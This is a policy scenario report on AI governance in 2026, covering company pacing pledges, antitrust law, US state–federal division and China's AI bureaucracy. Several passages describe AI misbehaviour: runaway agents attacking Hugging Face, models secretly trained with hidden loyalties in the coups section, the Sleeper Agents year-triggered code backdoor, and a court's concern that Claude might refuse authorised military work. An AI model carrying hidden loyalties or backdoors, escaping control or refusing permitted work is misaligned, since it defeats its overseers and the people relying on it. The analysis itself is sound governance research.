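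Companies also control the pace of AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, which means getting it to behave as its makers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its rivals, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

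Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The progress multiplier from *AI 2027* gives a rough idea of the cost. The company can keep using its old model while it waits, so it loses only the difference between the two:

research lost = weeks of waiting × (new multiplier − old multiplier)

If the new model raises the multiplier from 4 to 10, a two-week wait means losing 12 weeks of ordinary research, and if it raises the multiplier from 10 to 25, the loss is 30 weeks. Amodei calls the promise experimental. It becomes harder to keep as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a pause for checking would be most useful.

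Companies know things about their models that governments don't, because they observe the models during training. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants independent evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That would narrow the gap in knowledge, though the company may be paying its evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

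Frontier companies have no territory, police or armies. Their data centres are subject to the laws of the countries they are in, and their chips come through a supply chain that several governments can interrupt. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, and they could object to delays that cost them money.

A company can still try to influence the states that have what it lacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim call technology actors "power brokers" in the title of their April 2026 paper on the US–China race, *When the chips are down*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite that paper in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) when they say that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The companies don't all want the same thing from Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes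 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calling for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", while Amodei wants everyone to slow down but supports chip controls on China.

### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's runaway agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

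Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, also backed the call. Two companies had therefore agreed to let evaluators in, but none had committed to a specific pace of development. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its six-week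 delay and 14-day wait are its own decisions and don't bind anyone else.

OpenAI had made a more radical promise years earlier. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI would presumably have to decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

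The argument for a pact is that a company that delays alone gives its rivals six weeks to gain ground, whereas if they all delay, none falls behind. Competition lawyers object that this removes the pressure to compete, which benefits customers.

### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement whose sole purpose is to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, so a good motive is very unlikely to make it legal. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

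The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. Companies would be legally safer if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. They would then lack the agreement on pace that Amodei's second step requires.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly and seeking three times the consumers' losses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. As confirmation, they cite a later remark by OpenAI's Chris Lehane that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The case looks weak so far, because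 the statements show companies agreeing about evaluators and a general direction but not about how fast to go, and a company is free to slow down for its own reasons.

American officials have been discouraging about antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and permission to coordinate, because the regulations would protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet with worried companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 government statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. The statement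 doesn't clearly cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development.

The companies can probably discuss most safety problems without an antitrust exemption, as Altman and Lehane maintain, but agreeing to slow down would be much harder to defend legally. Lawfare argued in June that a coordinated pause might be the industry's most valuable safety measure and was also the one most likely to break antitrust law. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Even if they got one, it would apply only in the United States. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the companies would have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

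A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. Amodei says he would prefer such a law because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already asked for mandatory testing in June. Altman told G7 leaders that month that companies alone should not shape the technology's future (KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026)). The people best placed to run a private pact keep asking governments to take over, so the pact looks more like a stopgap than a new form of power.

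Critics suspect the requests are self-serving. Aidan Gomez of Cohere says a small group of companies with shared commercial interests can't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His suspicion and Amodei's fears may both be justified, since an executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still favour rules his own company can easily afford. Limiting the waiver to delays that outside evaluators recommend would reduce the conflict of interest, though it wouldn't help smaller companies influence the standards.

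### The Paris call

On 9 November President Macron gathered about 50 participants, in person and by video, for talks that ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to interrupt them. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Both promised to share warnings of serious incidents and publish test results that aren't sensitive.

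Press accounts differ on who signed. BetaKit lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan names the same six governments. Global News adds Japan, probably because Japan's prime minister took part in the talks. Britain's prime minister and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but neither country is among the six. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, and the EU had no official representative at the talks.

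The call is non-binding, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, agreed with the call's contents but told Global News that it would never work unless regulators followed it up.

The signatories could still benefit, because a government that hears about a runaway agent directly from the company needn't wait for Washington to pass on the news. The government could make the duty to report enforceable by putting it in a contract. The company might agree to report any serious incident within 72 hours or pay a fixed penalty, which local courts could collect from its revenue in that country.

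A promise of access would be less dependable, because a company can make compacts only about things its home government leaves it free to decide. If Anthropic had guaranteed Canada uninterrupted use of Fable, the American order in June would have forced it to break the guarantee.

### A laboratory under several governments

A company might therefore try to avoid having a single home government. The usual model for this is CERN, the physics laboratory on the French–Swiss border that twelve European states founded in 1954. Its members vote on its budget and pay according to their national income. In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum presented a blueprint for countries to pool computing infrastructure, data and talent in a similar way. Its contributors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium that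 would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

States would found and control both bodies. In the company-led version, one or more developers would hand their weights and research to a treaty organisation and keep running the laboratory. In return, they might get protection from seizure and an exemption from antitrust law. No leading company appears to have offered this, and shareholders would probably want a lot of money to give up control.

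Operating in several countries can also make a company easier to stop, depending on what it needs from each. Suppose it has sites in three countries, and each government independently has a 10% chance of closing its site in a given year. If the company needs all three sites to train a model, its chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If any one site can keep an existing model running, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Spreading out therefore protects the company's current service much better than its next training run. But allied governments might well act together, which would make the 0.1% estimate much too low.

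Organizations with shared ownership are also subject to politics. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages for banks around the world, cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because EU law required it to.

### When relocation would be credible

Anthropic thought the June order was unjustified but switched both models off the same day. Macron warned afterwards that American AI companies could lose value if Washington could turn off access like a light. That gives them a commercial reason to move some operations abroad, but moving the headquarters alone would do little. To keep going after an order, a company would need four things in place before it arrived:

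- a copy of the weights that someone outside American control can lawfully use
- enough chips abroad, owned by companies that Washington can't easily give orders to
- engineers willing to leave or already living elsewhere
- a host government prepared to resist American pressure, including threats to stop the supply of new chips

A model's weights are the easiest part of an AI company to carry abroad, but they may be the hardest to move legally. The June order restricted use by any foreign national, so officials would probably also try to stop a company from sending the weights to a foreign owner.

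A company could run an existing model abroad with a small number of chips, but it would need far more to train the next one. The estimate for a middle-power project was about $300 billion for chips and data centres, and 18 to 24 months for construction. A company that broke ground in early 2027 would have the sites between mid-2028 and early 2029. The US government could see the sites being built and refuse to license the chips. Mistral, which is already outside the United States, recently raised about 1% of the $300 billion for its data centres ($3.5 billion, according to The National's columnist).

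An American AI company can credibly threaten to leave the United States once it could train its next model with every American site closed, and none appears close to that. Until then, it can make such a threat to a small foreign market but not to its own country. It has more leverage at home over where it builds next, because a government can order a company to switch off a model much more easily than it can make it invest.

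### Score sheet for company power

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, either at least three frontier companies delay or cancel a model under an agreement that no government required, or a frontier company keeps a model available after its home government has ordered it to stop. Non-binding declarations don't count.

Suppose a middle-power government spends $12 million over four years on a small office that receives incident reports directly from companies. If this scenario has a 5% chance of happening, the office would have to save $240 million in it to break even. One early warning before an attack on a health service could plausibly save that much, and the office would be useful even if companies never gained any more power. The warning times are rough judgements.

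| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Sign contracts with companies on testing and incident reports; assume that a home government's order will override any promise of access | Take antitrust advice before discussing pace with rivals; record its own reasons for each delay | Washington decides whether to permit a joint slowdown or order one by law. Beijing decides whether Chinese companies may join foreign pacts |
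| Cost of the hedge | Low: a small office and some legal work | Low for advice and records; very high for data centres that could replace the American ones | Low for guidance; a broad exemption could help large companies to shut out new ones |
| Signposts | A company accepts penalties for late incident reports: about a year before such contracts spread | A court lets the consumers' lawsuit go to trial: a year or more before a verdict | The Justice Department issues guidance covering pace: several months before a pact. A company orders a million chips for foreign-owned sites: about two years before it could leave |

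## The United States divides over AI

On 3 November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress for the last two years of Donald Trump's presidency. The same day, they backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local votes, though Trump wants AI companies to build faster. In this branch, domestic disputes, more than competition with China, decide what American companies may build and sell.

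### What each body can block

In *AI 2027*, the president merges five companies' AI projects into a sixth. A real president who tried this would probably be sued. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. No statute authorized the seizure, so a president using the Defense Production Act would have a stronger case, but the companies could still ask a judge to suspend the merger.

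| Body | What it can block | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| President and agencies | Exports of chips and models; federal purchases; most bills, by veto | Cancel a state law |
| Congress | Federal spending; nominees and treaties, in the Senate | Pass a law over a veto without two-thirds of each house |
| States | Sales that break state rules; data centres | Control exports or sign treaties |
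| Courts | Unlawful acts by any of the others | Act before someone sues, or enforce a ruling without the executive's help |
| Companies and their staff | A release, a particular use, or their own research | Lawfully keep selling a model after a valid order to stop |
| Local voters and councils | New data centres nearby | Stop research, or most projects that already have approval |

Most of these powers affect buildings, sales and exports. Researchers rarely need anyone's permission to develop better training methods, so political division can delay a data centre for a year while algorithms keep improving on existing chips.

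Employees of AI companies have no formal veto, but the companies can't easily replace them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of staff protested. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Staff will lose some of this power if AI takes over more of their work.

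### Federal preemption

Under federal preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. That law must come from Congress or from an agency acting under powers that Congress gave it. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies.

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws without a new statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which cites a race with adversaries as a reason for curbing state regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from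 states with "onerous" AI laws.

The lawsuits may have had some effect without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the act once, so the suits were probably only part of the reason for the change.

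Congress could settle the matter, but its members disagree about whether a federal rule should be a ceiling or a floor. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. A federal deadline of five days would shorten California's in either case. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but a ceiling would impose five days everywhere.

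The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

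State regulation of AI has support in both parties. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress not to override state AI laws. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties want the federal government to handle national and international risks and leave states to govern AI's use in areas they already oversee. One draft bill would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, a period that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called "a lifetime in AI".

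The technology trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption. Its head, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He points out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they need to do it. Small companies would have the most trouble with such conflicts.

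### How one state's law reaches the others

A company that changes its training or safeguards to satisfy California will usually sell the same model in Texas. EU rules might spread the same way, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so they couldn't easily escape its regulators by refusing customers there. People outside California can also read the safety frameworks these companies publish to comply with its rules.

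California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, has a less direct effect. It creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers, while a companion law, AB 1405, requires all AI auditors who check compliance with state law to register by 2029. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but an audit can reduce a developer's liability if its AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a software trade group opposed both laws, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

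New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety protocols and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies with billions in revenue can easily afford these fines, so bad publicity may deter them more. Illinois has its own law, SB 315. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that these three states, along with Colorado and Texas, will keep setting the standard that companies have to meet.

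The administration argues that some state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business beyond the state's borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of those pigs are raised outside California. A state would have a weaker legal defense if it tried to control AI training in another state instead of sales in its own.

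### The executive against the laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to give way to the Pentagon because he feared it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate rules. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label issued under the other rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse authorised work because Anthropic builds restrictions into it.

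The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and stop contractors from using it for defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic can still prohibit a particular use, but the Pentagon can buy from a company that allows it. Other developers now have a commercial reason to leave such restrictions out of their military models. Officials showed with the June order that shut down Fable that they can also stop ordinary sales.

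Four days after the ruling, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes and the Associated Press report that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a case for deceiving customers.

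Trump has since put Jay Clayton in charge of a White House Super Intelligence Force. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI prosecutions and work with Clayton's, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The president also uses informal pressure, which is harder to challenge in court. After Trump lobbied its directors, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November. Huang had resigned 11 days earlier in a scandal over a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

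### The new majority in Congress

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

From January, House Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without any Republican votes. Their committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report misbehaving models and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and will be able to demand records from companies that refuse.

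Democrats agree that AI needs oversight but disagree on how far to limit its development. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI acting on someone's behalf breaks the law and causes harm. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus backed her, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

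The morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that Congress would pass a strong frontier AI law in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. National Law Review expects more investigations than laws. The numbers in Congress make that more likely, unless an AI disaster changes Republican minds. Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports an election-day poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, though the subject ranked last of five.

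### Local votes on data centres

Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Only five of the 27 were complete bans, and two were non-binding. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), so the results aren't representative of the country.

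Many of the restrictions apply only above 25 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a site under that limit could hold about 12,500 chips, and the 6-gigawatt project that middle powers might build would need 240 such sites. The limit therefore excludes frontier data centres but allows ordinary ones.

A company can get around one town's ban by building in the next town, but a statewide moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary statewide moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned American expansion. The new governors of Texas and Ohio both supported moratoriums in their campaigns, but Republicans still hold the Texas Senate and both houses in Ohio, so neither governor can count on passing one.

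Even a successful moratorium would reduce total capacity by much less than 45%. Suppose American data centres use 20 gigawatts and companies plan to add 10 next year. Delaying 45% of the addition would leave 25.5 gigawatts instead of 30, or 15% less. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that rents at existing sites may rise as new ones become harder to build. Local opposition could therefore strengthen the companies that already own the most compute.

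### Slower, faster or erratic

The best evidence that division slows development comes from data centres. More than 145 projects had been delayed or cancelled by early August, according to S&P Global figures that Betz cites. Yet Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts expect AI spending to stay strong in 2027. Some construction may move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, though Google could have had other reasons for it.

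Division could also speed up development. Deadlock in Congress leaves companies without binding federal safety rules, and the threat of a moratorium gives developers a reason to get sites approved early. These incentives are plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that they have made anyone build or train faster.

The evidence that policy has become erratic is stronger. Officials shut off Fable and allowed it back 18 days later. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. In November members of both parties pushed for a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

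Frequent rule changes are costly even if the rules don't get stricter on average. Suppose four bodies each have a 10% chance per year of making a decision that interrupts a two-year project. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A large company can respond by preparing several sites, but a small competitor may not be able to afford that.

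### A seizure of power aided by AI

In a constitutional crisis, officials disobey a binding ruling and nobody can make them comply. Suppose a court upholds California's order to halt a dangerous model, but the president tells the company to keep running it for the military. The company's executives would have to choose which government to obey.

American political conflicts still mostly go through the courts. *A Sobering Milestone* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that California filed its hundredth lawsuit against the Trump administration in October, 21 months into the president's term. The lawsuits are evidence of deep conflict, but also evidence that the state still expects court rulings to matter.

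*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar and published by Forethought, considers a worse outcome. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that did their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state could demand AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside a company could secretly train a model to be loyal to that person, and the model could build the same loyalty into later models. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover and break into military systems.

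The claim that human refusal matters has good historical support. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted to end it within hours. There is also some experimental evidence that developers could hide a loyalty in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, though the experiment does not show that a model could serve a conspirator competently for years.

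Nobody has yet seized a country this way, and current AI can't replace most of an army. Dividing power among many American institutions also protects the country, because states run elections and several companies have frontier models. Merging the companies, as the president does in *AI 2027*, would remove one of these protections.

One defence is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But the appeals court accepted Anthropic's built-in restrictions as a reason for the Pentagon to exclude the company. Congress could write the required refusals into law so that they didn't depend on a company's preferences, but a president who wanted unconditional obedience would presumably veto the bill.

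### Promises to foreign governments

A foreign government that signs an AI agreement has to consider whether the next president will keep it. Let *B* be what China gains if both countries observe a training cap, *K* what it loses if it holds back and the United States then leaves, and *r* the chance that the United States leaves. Signing pays when:

*r* < *B* / (*B* + *K*)

In an invented example, China gains $100 billion if an agreement with the United States holds and loses $300 billion if the United States leaves. China can then expect to benefit only if the chance of an American exit is below 25%. Beijing might well put that chance higher, since Trump's term ends in January 2029.

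The Iran nuclear deal is a precedent for any government considering an AI agreement with the United States. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that a future president could revoke the agreement it was negotiating with Barack Obama, and Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. A treaty would be more durable but would need 67 votes in the Senate.

Congress and the courts can also weaken a president's bargaining position. Washington could offer China better chips in return for observing a cap, but if Congress permanently banned their export, the president would need a new law to make that offer. The Supreme Court has struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, so other countries have reason to doubt threats of similar tariffs.

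Division can occasionally make a commitment more believable, because a policy that both parties vote for is likely to survive a change of president. Export controls on chips have that support, while the AI dialogue with China depends heavily on Trump. Beijing therefore has good reason to believe American threats to withhold chips and less reason to believe offers to supply them.

### Score sheet for American division

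This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, a state, a court or Congress delays the training or release of a frontier model by at least three months against the president's wishes, or if statewide moratoriums halt at least a third of planned American data-centre capacity for a year. This definition excludes a seizure of power, which would be far worse. Checking models for hidden loyalties helps guard against that.

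If a company spends $50 million on land options and grid applications in a second region, and this branch has a 20% probability, the spending has to save $250 million in the branch to break even. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre more than $500 million, so avoiding delay at even one modest site could plausibly save enough. The warning times are rough judgements.

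| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Build ties with Congress and large states as well as the White House; prepare sites for displaced data centres | Prepare sites in several regions; meet the strictest state's rules; let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties | Washington seeks votes from both parties for any AI agreement. Beijing asks for benefits early instead of relying on later promises |
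| Cost of the hedge | Low for diplomacy; moderate for sites and power | Moderate for sites; low for compliance with similar rules | Low in money, but negotiations take longer and either side may walk away |
| Signposts | Congress makes chip export limits permanent: several months before new rules bite | Texas or Ohio legislators take up a moratorium: a few months. Congress chooses a floor or a ceiling: six months to a year | Officials openly defy a court ruling on AI: little or no warning. A treaty attracts 11 Republican senators: several months before ratification |

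## China divides over AI

In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large shipments to the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese AI companies wanted them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips equalled roughly 30% of the AI compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. Beijing probably would have let them in if it had cared only about catching up with the United States.

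In this branch, disputes among Chinese leaders, ministries, provinces and companies decide how fast the country's AI advances and who controls it.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

Brødsgaard traces the term "fragmented authoritarianism" to a 1988 study by the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. They found that authority below China's top leaders is split among bodies that can't give each other orders. A ministry and a province have the same rank, for instance, so a project that needs both goes ahead only if they strike a deal. Outsiders usually see the finished policy but not the bargaining that produced it.

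*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) explains that the bargaining grew in the 1980s because local governments had gained money from outside the central budget and leaders punished officials less often for backing losing proposals. The evidence came mostly from economic agencies, and the theory never held that the top leaders were powerless.

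Punishment has since returned, with Party disciplinary bodies sanctioning 680,000 people between January and September 2026, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (2026). *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) asks whether the theory still fits China under Xi Jinping, and Brødsgaard prefers "integrated fragmentation", which gives more weight to the Party's role in holding the system together. But officials afraid to object can still delay an order or carry it out to suit themselves. In a speech published in October, Xi complained that some directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly", and that some officials proclaim loyalty while doing as they like.

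### Ministries with different aims

Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, sets out which bodies handle AI.

| Body | Main interest in AI |
|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic growth, computing capacity and getting businesses to use AI |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Political control of what models say, and more recently hacking and loss of control |
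| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Factories, applications and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Long-term research and reducing dependence on foreign technology |

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese leaders apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate the other agencies, but they never announced this, and Sheehan can't tell how well the arrangement works. In 2024, several agencies competed to run a national AI safety institute. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC. The association may have no power of its own.

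Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that China has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. This complicates the talks with Washington on testing. The Cyberspace Administration of China makes companies test their models before release but has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials, and the diplomats who have that experience can't order a test.

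### Provinces with too many data centres

In 2021 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to build data centres in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. Energy planners also saw it as a way to use surplus wind and solar power, as Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) explains. Local governments competed for projects with subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. TechRadar reports that they announced more than 500 projects nationwide and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, with up to 80% of the new capacity reportedly idle. Many sites were too far from their customers and lacked fast data links and skilled staff.

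Building a data centre can make sense for each province even when the country as a whole loses money. As an invented example, suppose ten provinces each consider a data centre costing 5 billion yuan, but there are only enough customers for four. A data centre with customers is worth 8 billion yuan, and an empty one is worth nothing. If all ten build, the country spends 50 billion to gain 32 billion. But a provincial leader who expects to move to another post before most of the loans fall due may count only 2 billion of the cost. With a 40% chance of finding customers, the data centre has an expected value of 3.2 billion, which is more than the 2 billion the leader counts. If all ten leaders reason this way, they all build. Xi has complained about officials like this, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. He also asked whether every province really had to develop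 AI, computing power and electric cars.

Beijing has responded by telling data centres to use at least 60% of their capacity and barring large new ones in cities where existing ones run below 50%. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that developers had scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. By June 2026, the industry ministry put average use at 71.4% nationwide, according to Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths*. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high figure, and the average can be high even if some sites in the west are empty. Still, demand for AI has grown so much that the old estimate of 80% idle is probably badly out of date.

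Scattered computing capacity is a problem even when it is in use. The county of Jiashan, near Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre that can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, according to *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026). If local officials measure speed as Nvidia does, that equals about 15,000 H100 chips, which would need more than two and a half years to repeat Grok 4's training run. A centre in the city of Lichuan, which Global Times praises for running at over 80% of capacity, would need about 260 years. Both centres can run models for customers, but neither can train a frontier model alone.

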